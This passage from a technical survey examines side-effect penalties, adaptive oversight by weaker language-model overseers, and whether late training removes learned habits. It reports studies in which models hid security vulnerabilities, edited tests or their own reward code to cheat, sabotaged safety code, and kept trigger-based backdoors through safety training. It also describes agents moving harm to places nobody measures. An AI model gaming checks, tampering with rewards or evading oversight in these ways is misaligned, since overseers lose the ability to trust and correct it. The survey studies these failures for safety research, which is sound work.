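All of these methods change λ during training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies nearly the same update to an agent that has finished training. Its penalty is modelled on attainable utility preservation, but it uses scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, instead of measuring the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

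At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). One of them is a safe default a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ(a) adds up how much each overseer's score for a differs from its score for a₀. The system then

1. chooses the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a);
2. observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures the harm done;
3. sets λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the average loss that the designer will accept.

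The language models' weights never change, so the agent does not learn caution or bad habits from the penalty. It would propose the same harmful actions again if λ dropped to zero.

The guarantee comes from conformal decision theory, a way of adjusting decisions so that the average loss stays near a target. Adding up the updates and rearranging gives

average loss after t + 1 steps = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀)/(η(t + 1)).

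To limit the average loss, it is enough to show that λ can't grow forever. Let λ̄ be the value at which the penalty outweighs the extra utility of every action except the default. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the default, the loss is zero, and λ falls. So λ never exceeds λ̄ + η, and the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1).

If λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the second term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000.

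The proof makes no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. It assumes that the default never causes a loss, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that the system observes each loss exactly and immediately. Delays of up to D steps add D/(t + 1) to the bound, which could be large for side effects that take a long time to appear.

A low starting value is riskier here than in training. Suppose a harmful action has one unit more utility than the default and a penalty of 1. With λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the agent takes the harmful action eleven times before λ exceeds 1. Starting at λ̄ avoids this, and the agent loses only some usefulness while λ comes down. The agent already knows the task, so a period of inaction can't stop it from learning it.

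The guarantee also allows harm to come in bursts. In the basic version of the rule, λ can go below zero. After 1,000 harmless steps, it would have fallen by 5. If the situation then became dangerous, the agent could cause harm about 53 times in a row before λ returned to zero, and the average loss would still be about 5%. Overman and Bayati stop λ at zero in their main experiment, which prevents this build-up without weakening the bound. They acknowledge that a long-run average is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes.

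That experiment used 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch was the default. With 50% probability, the researchers told it to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after reading four random files from the project.

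The paper doesn't make the comparison in the last column below. That column shows the expected share of problems solved by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the default patch and the most thorough one, with the odds set to give the same rate of vulnerable patches.

| Target α | Vulnerable patches accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
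| 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system met its targets closely, as the theorem predicts. The overseers seem to have contributed little, although Overman and Bayati present the result as weaker overseers successfully constraining a stronger agent. Random choice would have solved only one to four fewer problems out of 300. The proof holds even with poor overseers, because λ then simply rises until the agent takes the default often enough. At α = 0.05, the system accepted 15 vulnerable patches and solved seven more problems than the default alone.

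The update adapted well to changing conditions. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of accepted vulnerabilities stayed at 6.1%, against a target of 5%. It rose to 18.2% under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

Another experiment used text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing goals. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and the reward from 54.0 to 49.0. In another, the same target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the agent lost almost a quarter of its reward.

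### What the measure leaves out

A feedback rule controls the measured cost, which may differ from the actual harm. Suppose an agent causes 60 units of damage per episode but the measure records only 24. With a limit of 25, the penalty coefficient λ falls by 0.01 per round until it reaches zero. The agent then trains on the task alone while the damage continues.

The agent can also cause this gap itself. While λ is high, training rewards any change that lowers the measured cost, including moving the damage to where nobody measures it. Once the measured cost drops below the limit, λ falls, which weakens the penalty on measured damage. A constant coefficient also misses unmeasured damage, but it keeps penalising measured damage at the same rate. If the two tend to occur together, for example because both come from moving too fast, the constant penalty continues to reduce both.

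A side-effect measure can also make the opposite error and count changes that the agent didn't cause. On SafeLife boards with spawners, natural change alone could exceed the limit, so λ would rise even if the agent did nothing. A feedback rule would probably keep raising λ until the agent destroyed the spawners, as Wainwright and Eckersley's removal agent did.

Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the measured loss average out over time, but systematic ones don't. If the measure misses half of all harmful actions and λ holds the recorded rate at 5%, the true rate is 10%. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged, so the loss was exact. Someone using the method on real patches would have to find the vulnerabilities first. In the text games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games and also counted the violations that set λ, so it might have failed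 to recognise the same kinds of harm in both roles.

A coarse measure can have a similar effect. Overman and Bayati also built a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without harming animals, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. They compared their adjustable λ with a constant one at nearly equal violation rates (22.9% and 22.5%). The adjustable λ earned more reward (70 against 62), and its violation rate varied much less between runs. But the loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many. In their two sample runs of 70 steps, the agent harmed 88 animals in summer and 19 in winter with the constant λ, and 61 and 55 with the adjustable one. The adjustable λ reduced harm in summer and allowed more in winter, as intended, but the total rose from 107 to 116.

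A designer can look for such gaps with a second measure that isn't used to set λ, such as SafeLife's separate test measure. If λ falls during training while the damage on that test stays the same or grows, the agent has met the limit without becoming more careful.

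## Early habits, network resets and lost plasticity

An agent that has learned to cause fewer side effects may still be affected by what it learned before the penalty applied. It might take a long time to improve, or it might cause many side effects again on unfamiliar levels. These two forms of habit persistence need different tests.

### Four forms of habit persistence

The tests below compare agents that received the penalty late with agents penalised from the start or after a shorter warm start.

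| Form | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover side effects | The agent ends training with more side effects than one penalised from the start | Train both at λ* until their side effects stop falling, then compare agents with similar task performance |
| Carelessness in new situations | The agent is careful on its training levels but not elsewhere | Measure how much each agent's side effects increase on levels it has never seen |
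| Relapse | Careless behaviour returns quickly once the penalty is lifted | Set λ to 0, continue training and count the steps until the side effects return |
| Slow correction | The agent needs longer to learn caution | Count the steps at λ* until side effects fall below a chosen level, after warm starts of different lengths |

The test for leftover side effects has to compare agents that perform the task equally well, because idle agents cause few side effects. For example, any working agent would seem to cause too many side effects beside the nearly motionless finger-spin agents of Freitag and colleagues. The clearest case of leftover side effects is still the second river grid of Shperberg and colleagues, where agents that started under a loose limit kept breaking the final one.

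Few of the experiments so far could have detected carelessness in new situations. Turner and his colleagues tested their agents on the training levels. Wainwright and Eckersley used separate test levels, but they did not compare their agents with ones that had a constant penalty.

Relapse requires further training. Setting λ to zero doesn't change a finished policy, because the agent doesn't normally observe λ. If training continues, any agent will eventually become careless when carelessness earns more reward, as the clumsy route does in the earlier example. The important difference is how quickly this happens. An agent penalised late may relapse faster, because its networks may still store most of the clumsy route, whereas an agent penalised from the start has to discover it. Fast relapse could be a problem with feedback schedules, because they sometimes lower λ.

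Slow correction matters most when training stops soon after the penalty reaches full strength, as it did with Turner's linear ramp. Agents that correct slowly can still end up with the same final scores as those that correct quickly. Freitag and colleagues varied the length of the warm start but compared only final scores, so their results don't show whether a longer warm start slowed the agents' adaptation.

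### Resetting the agent when the penalty arrives

Freitag and colleagues also ran the most direct experiments on what an agent carries over from its warm start. When the penalty began, they either replaced the trained networks with new, random ones or emptied the replay buffer. The results differed between the two versions of their study.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | TD3 | Soft actor-critic |
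| Start of the penalty | Full strength at once | Linear rise over 200,000 steps |
| Tasks | Finger spin, walker run, cartpole swing-up | Finger spin, pulling a cube with a tool |
| Random seeds | 4 | 2 |
| Effect of new networks | Much worse performance | Unstable at first, then a similar final level |
| Effect of an empty buffer | Little difference | More variable reward, then a similar final level |

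New networks may have done so much worse in 2024 because the penalty began at full strength. This put them in nearly the same position as an agent trained on the full reward from the start. Their only advantage was a buffer of experience from a more skilled agent, which wasn't enough. They had enough time to train, since the switch on these tasks usually came within about the first 300,000 of 2 million steps.

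In the 2026 experiment, the penalty weight had reached only a quarter of its target by 50,000 steps after the reset. This gave the new networks something like a second warm start, with time to relearn the task before the penalty became heavy. But the algorithm had also changed, to soft actor-critic, and its bonus for randomness may have helped. Repeating the 2024 experiment with a gradual penalty would separate these explanations.

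The gradual rise in the penalty weight also makes the buffer result harder to interpret. Freitag and colleagues point out that an agent with an empty buffer still collects many samples while the weight is small. Emptying the buffer once therefore removes only part of the early experience.

Both experiments test whether early skill helps, but they weren't designed to test whether early carelessness persists. Replacing the networks removes the agent's skill and its bad habits together. The drop in 2024 means that losing the skill hurt the agents more than losing any bad habits helped them, but they may still have had such habits.

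The 2026 result is slightly more informative about habits. If the old networks had preserved a habit that permanently lowered the reward, the new networks should have ended with a higher reward, but they didn't. This evidence is weak because it comes from two seeds and two tasks. The reward also combines task performance with the penalty, so a skilful agent that moves roughly could score the same as a less skilful one that moves smoothly.

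A better test would give both groups the same slow ramp and compare the side effects of agents that do the task equally well. If the agents with new networks caused less damage, a careless habit had probably persisted in the old networks. The penalty should also cover effects on the surroundings, not just the agent's own movements.

### Less exploration as the policy becomes confident

In the earlier example, a long warm start reduced careful attempts from one in ten to one in a thousand. We can estimate how much this slows the correction by using the same softmax policy and assuming the agent always attempts the job.

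Let c be the probability that an attempt is careful. The training signal towards care is proportional to c(1 − c), and c responds to this signal at a rate that is also proportional to c(1 − c). So c grows in proportion to c²(1 − c)². Starting from c₀, the time until half of the attempts are careful is proportional to

1/c₀ − 1/(1 − c₀) + 2 ln((1 − c₀)/c₀).

This is about 13 for c₀ = 0.1 and about 1,013 for c₀ = 0.001. The agent with the longer warm start takes about 76 times as long to correct its behaviour, though both agents eventually learn the same policy. PPO rescales its updates, so the real difference may be much smaller. But an agent that is careful once in a thousand attempts still needs about a thousand attempts, on average, to see one careful example.

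For robots, PPO usually draws each action from a normal distribution. The network sets the mean, and the standard deviation σ determines how much the agent explores. If a careful movement requires an action at least one unit above the mean, the agent tries such an action 16% of the time when σ = 1, but only about 0.003% when σ = 0.25.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found a further problem with a small σ. They prove, under some assumptions, that as σ shrinks, the training gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and its steepest rate of change grows in proportion to 1/σ². An update that was once a sensible size can then overshoot. Their measurements on a simulated robot arm broadly matched both predictions.

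Grieco and colleagues then tested whether restoring exploration helps an agent adapt. The seven-joint arm first learned to move its hand to target positions. They then locked its base joint and trained it for 500 more iterations. In some runs they reset σ to its initial value of 1 and kept the trained network. In others they did not reset σ and used an entropy bonus of 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

With σ reset, the simulated arm solved the changed task within 100 iterations. Grieco and colleagues also tested one policy from each group on a real arm, using 50 target positions. The policy trained after the reset averaged 0.045, while the others averaged between −0.013 and −0.009. More exploration was enough for the old network to adapt, so it had evidently not lost the ability to learn the new task.

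This suggests increasing σ, or the entropy bonus, when a side-effect penalty begins. However, Grieco and colleagues changed the robot, not the reward. A locked joint makes the old behaviour fail at its task, whereas behaviour that causes side effects can still complete the task after a penalty is added. Extra random actions may not lead a SafeLife agent to a different building site. They can also cause damage, so this remedy is best suited to a simulator.

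### A critic trained on the old reward

During a warm start, the critic learns to predict returns that don't include the penalty. If the agent's usual behaviour incurs a penalty of 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the critic's estimate is too high by 50 when the penalty begins.

Many critics correct their estimates gradually, using their own estimate for the next state. In the simplest case, with a separate estimate for every state, each complete round of updates removes 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes 69 rounds.

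Meanwhile, the actor may be learning from misleading estimates. Soft actor-critic and TD3 train the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic can still overrate an action whose damage comes several steps later. Storing the two rewards separately gives the critic correct data about the new penalty, but the critic still has to learn from it.

Training separate critics for reward and cost, as Stooke and colleagues do, can avoid this delay. The cost critic can train throughout the warm start, while λ is still zero. When the penalty begins, the algorithm already has an estimate of the damage each action leads to and only has to start weighting it.

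An outdated critic should therefore slow the agent down without leaving a permanent habit, as long as the critic's network can still learn the new values, which some networks have trouble doing.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) is an early study of this problem that used image classifiers instead of agents. Ash and Adams trained one network on half of a set of images and then on the whole set, and compared it with a new network trained on the whole set from the start. Their "warm start" means only that training began from existing weights, with no change of reward.

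The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer network on images outside its training set. SGD and Adam are two common algorithms for updating a network's weights.

| Images | Algorithm | New network | Trained on half the images first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The networks fitted their training images about equally well, so the difference appeared only on new images. Just a few passes through the first half of the data caused some damage. Ash and Adams largely removed it by shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before the second stage.

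The first half of the images had correct labels, so these networks had not learned anything false. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the early labels are wrong. In one experiment, they started with incorrect labels for all the training images and corrected a fixed number after each pass, so that all were correct after 1,000 passes. They then trained the network on the correct labels for another 1,500 passes.

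Final accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but accuracy on new images was considerably lower than for a network with correct labels throughout. Accuracy on new images had also stopped improving, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped. The same happened when the early labels were random and changed after each pass, and when the network started with few images and gradually received more.

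Correcting the labels is like ramping the penalty up linearly and then training for a long time at λ*. If penalties work the same way, an agent could become careful on its training levels but remain careless on new ones. A slow ramp or more training at λ* might not prevent this. But a warm start should do less harm than false labels, because the task reward is part of the final reward, whereas a false label contradicts the correct one.

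Igl and colleagues' remedy for agents is to train a new network to copy the current policy, then continue training the copy. With PPO, this improved performance on new levels in several games. In one of them, Climber, performance improved on new levels but not on the training levels, which suggests that the new network had learned a more general version of much the same behaviour. The method might therefore reduce careless behaviour in new situations. It is less promising for leftover side effects, because a network that copies the policy accurately also copies the behaviour that causes them.

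In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that early experience can also damage an agent's performance on its own training task. They define "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit to early experience in a way that harms later learning. In an extreme demonstration, a soft actor-critic agent collected 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

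In a second experiment, they trained an agent with nine network updates per step instead of one, and the agent performed badly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings, which quickly learned to do well. The first agent had collected useful experience but couldn't learn from it. If a side-effect penalty is introduced late in training, an agent might similarly fail to learn from the careful attempts in its buffer.

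As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Across tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, this raised soft actor-critic's typical score from 501 to 656. It raised the score of DrQ, a related algorithm that learns from camera images, from 569 to 762. DrQ had also failed on a version of the cartpole task with rare rewards, although about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal. With regular resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy.

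These resets improved performance, whereas the one in Freitag and colleagues' 2024 study reduced it. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments the reward never changed, so the new networks could return to the old behaviour and then improve on it. In the 2024 study, the new networks had to learn under a heavy penalty that made inaction attractive. The benefit of resets also increased with the number of updates per step, and soft actor-critic gained most at 32 updates. Freitag and colleagues used one update per step, so overfitting to early experience was probably less severe.

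The two studies also disagree about emptying the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues found that doing so regularly did great harm, while Freitag and colleagues found that doing so once hardly mattered. When the networks are new, the buffer holds everything that remains of earlier training. Freitag and colleagues kept the trained networks when they emptied the buffer, so the agent retained its skill.

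### Repeated changes and PPO

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn something new after earlier training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. One of their tests, as Grieco and colleagues describe it, used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, whose friction with the ground changed to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00 every 2 million steps.

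According to the summary in *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO could adjust the robot's gait at first but became less able to do so during long training, and its performance eventually collapsed. Changing the Adam optimizer's settings delayed the collapse, and a penalty on large network weights prevented it. Dohare and colleagues got the best results by combining that penalty with continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a small share of the least useful weights.

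Grieco and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded σ, which earlier comparisons of these remedies had left out. The two remedies that prevented the collapse also kept σ from shrinking as much. Ordinary PPO performed just as well when Grieco and colleagues made its σ follow the same path as in the runs with the weight penalty, which suggests that much of the apparent damage to the network was a loss of exploration.

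Lowering the learning rate as σ shrank also prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Stable training was therefore not enough for the robot to adapt to new ground. Similarly, under a penalty schedule, the learning curve could look healthy while the agent's side effects hardly change.

A warm start changes the reward only once, so it may cause less loss of plasticity than a long series of friction changes. *Plasticine* (2025), which describes tools for studying this loss, states that it gets worse as the environment changes more. By that reasoning, a feedback schedule that keeps moving λ up and down could be riskier than a single switch or a short ramp.

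### Measuring plasticity before adding the penalty

The cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). Researchers have linked it to inactive neurons, growing weights and changes in the shape of the training objective, but none of these reliably shows whether a network can still learn. A more direct test is to train the network on something new and see how well it learns.

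Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, did this by adding random offsets to a network's own outputs and training it briefly to reproduce the results. They define plasticity as the share of the initial error that this training removes:

plasticity = (error before − error after)/error before.

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

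They applied the test to the critics of soft actor-critic agents on three simulated tasks with noisy observations or actions. On the hardest settings, plasticity fell most very early in training. A short warm start may therefore not avoid the loss, but an agent penalised from the start goes through the same early stage. The late-penalised agent is at a disadvantage mainly because it has more to change afterwards.

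Low plasticity was not always harmful. On the four-legged running task, most agents that did no better than random behaviour had severe plasticity loss. On the easier two-legged running task, agents with more plasticity did slightly worse, if anything. With the noisiest observations, ordinary soft actor-critic failed on the four-legged task mainly because the critic's estimates grew out of control.

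A designer could run this test on a copy of the agent at the end of the warm start. If plasticity is low, replacing the networks may help, but λ should then start near zero again and rise slowly, because an agent with new networks can't yet do the task. If plasticity is high and the side effects still don't fall under the penalty, the more likely causes are too little exploration or a penalty that doesn't make careful work the best policy. New networks wouldn't fix a badly designed penalty, and the agent would lose the skill it gained during the warm start.

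## Whether later penalties remove learned behaviour in language models

Developers often train a language model in one stage and try to correct its behaviour in the next, so language models offer direct evidence on whether a behaviour persists after the reward that produced it is removed. They are an imperfect substitute for side-effect experiments. The behaviour is mostly reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task, for example by editing the test that checks the answer. The correction often consists of new training examples rather than a penalty with an adjustable coefficient. A language model also has many abilities before either stage begins, so if it stops reward hacking, it can often fall back on answers it could already write, whereas a SafeLife agent that stops using its clumsy route has to learn another.

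### Correcting one habit and testing another

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model in a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. In the first, it earned reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then placed it in an environment it had never trained in, where it edited the code that calculated its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials.

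Retraining the model to behave well in the early environments made it tamper with its reward less often, but didn't stop it completely. The retraining never penalised tampering itself, so it tested whether correcting mild gaming also removes the more serious kind that developed from it. The starting rate was only about one in 700, so the difference between reducing tampering and eliminating it is only a handful of cases.

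In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models in coding environments used for real training. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users, which nobody had trained them to do. The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the bad behaviour disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

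The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it may have failed because of its narrow coverage rather than its timing. More varied safety training worked better. Preventing the cheating and inoculation prompting both worked when applied from the start of reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. It reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, presumably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with bad conduct in general. It is not much use against side effects, because it does not stop the behaviour, and with side effects the damage itself is the problem.

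### Old behaviour in familiar surroundings

Dubiński and colleagues looked more closely for leftover behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, they asked it eight open-ended questions, both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code training.

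After 10,000 good examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. A little of the misaligned behaviour survived when the coding instruction was added. The rate was then 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never trained on insecure code. Three trained models each answered the eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400.

In the same study, the correction worked much worse when the researchers mixed the good examples with the insecure code in a single training set. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction, but still appeared well behaved on the plain questions. The amounts of data may have differed, but another plausible reason for the gap is that a mixed set rewards the insecure code until the last step, and a model can satisfy both kinds of example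 by behaving badly only around code. An agent that faces a side-effect penalty in some training environments but not in others could learn the same kind of distinction, regardless of when the penalty starts.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as evidence that late correction fails. The researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. This is weaker evidence about habits that models pick up in ordinary training, because the researchers chose a trigger that the later training would not normally contain, so the models had few chances to misbehave and be corrected. An agent that has learned to break things on the way to its goal will keep doing so once the penalty is introduced, and will be penalised for it unless the damage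 goes unmeasured.

Correction after training can also carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in existing models, including reward hacking, flattery and deception. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

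These habits came from the models' ordinary training, which makes them more realistic than implanted ones. The researchers also used about 2,400 examples to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its scores on the ten behaviours approached those of the released model. Breadth mattered here too, because methods that the agents tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise. The main experiments used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. However, the scores measure how far a method moved the model towards perfect behaviour, so a large improvement can leave some of the habit in place. Nobody knew which training data had produced each habit, so the researchers could not repeat the test by Dubiński and colleagues, which used reminders of the training data.

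### Penalising cheating before it spreads

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an early correction with a later one. In its task, a model solves an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file that contains the test. It cheats if the test passes but the puzzle is unsolved, for instance because it rewrote the test to accept anything.

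The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, which had cheated in nearly 190 of them (about 1.2%). They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat without the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it still almost never cheated at first, but reinforcement learning raised the rate to 80–90%, and the rate was over 96% in the final evaluation.

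They tried several remedies on this model. The penalties subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for a cheating answer.

| Remedy | When it applied | Cheating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Over 96% in the final evaluation | Declined as cheating spread |
| Penalty for cheating | Reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Strict instruction not to edit the test | Reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
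| Milder instruction | Reinforcement learning | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Cheating examples removed | Before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

The strict instruction produced something like inaction, since the model stopped cheating and also stopped solving puzzles. Removing the examples worked best. It would be easy to conclude that a late penalty leaves a residue that early prevention avoids, but the penalty had another weakness. A cheating answer still earned 1 − p, where p is the size of the penalty, while an honest failure earned nothing. If the model can solve a puzzle with probability q, cheating pays better whenever

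q < 1 − p.

With p = 0.25, cheating gives a higher expected reward on any puzzle that the model solves less than 75% of the time. Even with p = 0.75, this is true of puzzles it solves less than 25% of the time. Some of the remaining cheating may therefore have been the best policy under the reward, in which case starting the penalty earlier would not have removed it.

A penalty of 1 would have closed this gap. Khalifa and colleagues avoided that setting because they equate it with training on the true reward, which needs an exact check of every answer. But cheating in their environment always involves editing a file. They note that a simple file comparison detects this, and the same comparison would work just as well for a penalty of 1.

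The penalty also applied from the first step of reinforcement learning, when the model had seen cheating but hardly ever did it, so it stopped a habit from growing. The researchers report no run in which the penalty began after cheating had taken over. In such a run, the penalty might have no effect on some problems. The researchers trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others. If every answer in a group cheats, they all receive the same penalty, and it cancels out.

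Suppose each group has 16 answers and the model cheats on each one independently. It would cheat on all 16 in 7% of groups if its cheating rate were 85%, in 52% if it were 96%, and in 85% if it were 99%. When Khalifa and colleagues sampled the fully trained model's answers with ordinary randomness, it cheated 85% of the time, so a late penalty would still have affected most groups. The real share of affected groups could be lower, because answers to the same puzzle tend to resemble each other.

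Those groups would also need to contain correct answers. An honest failure earns less than a penalised cheat, so a group containing only cheats and failures would push the model further towards cheating. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models abandoned correct solutions as cheating spread. If the penalty started at that point, training would have few correct answers to reinforce, just as it would have few careful attempts to reinforce in an agent that had almost stopped taking the careful route.

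The researchers also tested whether cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They counted the solutions that passed the visible tests by exploiting them, for example by copying in the expected values. The rate was 3% for the original model and 38% after fine-tuning and unpenalised reinforcement learning. Increasing the penalty reduced it to 15%. On a second set of problems, from LeetCode, the rate fell from 14% to 3%. The model evidently learned more from the penalty than to leave one test file alone, but on HumanEval it still cheated about five times as often as it had before any of this training. This could be carelessness in new situations, one of the forms of habit persistence distinguished earlier, but showing that would require running the same test on the model trained without cheating examples.

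Another result supports suppressing a behaviour before the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks ended up cheating in 49.8% of its responses by writing its own test function that always passed. An extra training term suppressed the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy. The paper suggests that this works because the model samples the exploit less often, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it.

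### Penalties that start when a habit appears

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, added penalties only after habits had started to spread. They trained models for counselling and creative writing using a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 answers and looked for behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour too much. Each new penalty subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any answer with that behaviour, so in effect each habit had a short warm start without a penalty, followed by a jump to the full penalty.

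Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the new method, it grew in the same way until a penalty for it took effect. In general, the most common habits became much rarer after the jump but persisted at low rates until training ended, while less common ones disappeared within a few steps. At the end, replies contained fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. The final score on an external counselling benchmark was also better with penalties, at 3.80 compared with 3.37 without them.

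Some habits may have persisted because the reward model favoured the behaviour by more than 0.5 in some replies, which would make it worth keeping. The push against a habit also weakens as the habit becomes rare, so the last few cases could take a long time to remove. In the softmax model from earlier, the push is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the share of answers with the habit, so it is less than a tenth as strong at h = 2% as at 50%.

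It is harder to be sure that the rarer habits were gone, because the method drops a penalty once no answer in a training step triggers it. A habit that occurs once in 500 answers has about a 36% chance of being absent from a batch of 512.

Baldo and colleagues did not train a model with all the penalties in place from the first step. The closest they came was to retrain the reward model on examples of the habits they had found, then train a new policy with it. The new policy exploited the reward model through mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. Correcting the reward early therefore seems to have prevented many of the old habits, but not the exploitation. Designers can penalise a habit from the start of training only if they have already seen it, usually because an earlier agent learned it.

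*IR³* (2026) proposes a feedback schedule that sets a limit on estimated reward hacking, for use on models that already exploit their reward. Like the other feedback schedules, it can't respond to anything its measure doesn't detect.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers can return to a saved copy of a model from before it learned an unwanted behaviour, instead of correcting the current model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the two approaches over four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preferences, retrained the reward model and trained the policy against it with PPO for 6,000 steps. The preferences came from a much larger reward model instead of human judges.

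The policies reset to the original checkpoint at the start of every round kept improving, while those that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover. Their average score from the simulated judges never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been retrained on their own recent answers. Starting each round from a blend of old and new weights produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

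This is one of the clearest failures of late correction. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to the loss of randomness during long training, which fits the earlier evidence on exploration. Training also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, apparently even when that starting point already had the bad habits. This penalty may have contributed to the failure, but its coefficient was only 0.0001, so the effect was probably small. The models were very small by current standards (the policy had 410 million parameters), and larger reward models made the blended starting point work better.

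The original checkpoint could already follow instructions, so going back to it set the model back much less than starting again with random new networks set back Freitag and colleagues' robots. An agent with a warm start has no such checkpoint at the beginning, because it can't do the task yet. Its designer could save copies during the warm start. If side effects stay high under the penalty, the designer could then go back to a copy that could already do the task but still tried different ways of doing it.

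### Starting safety training partway through

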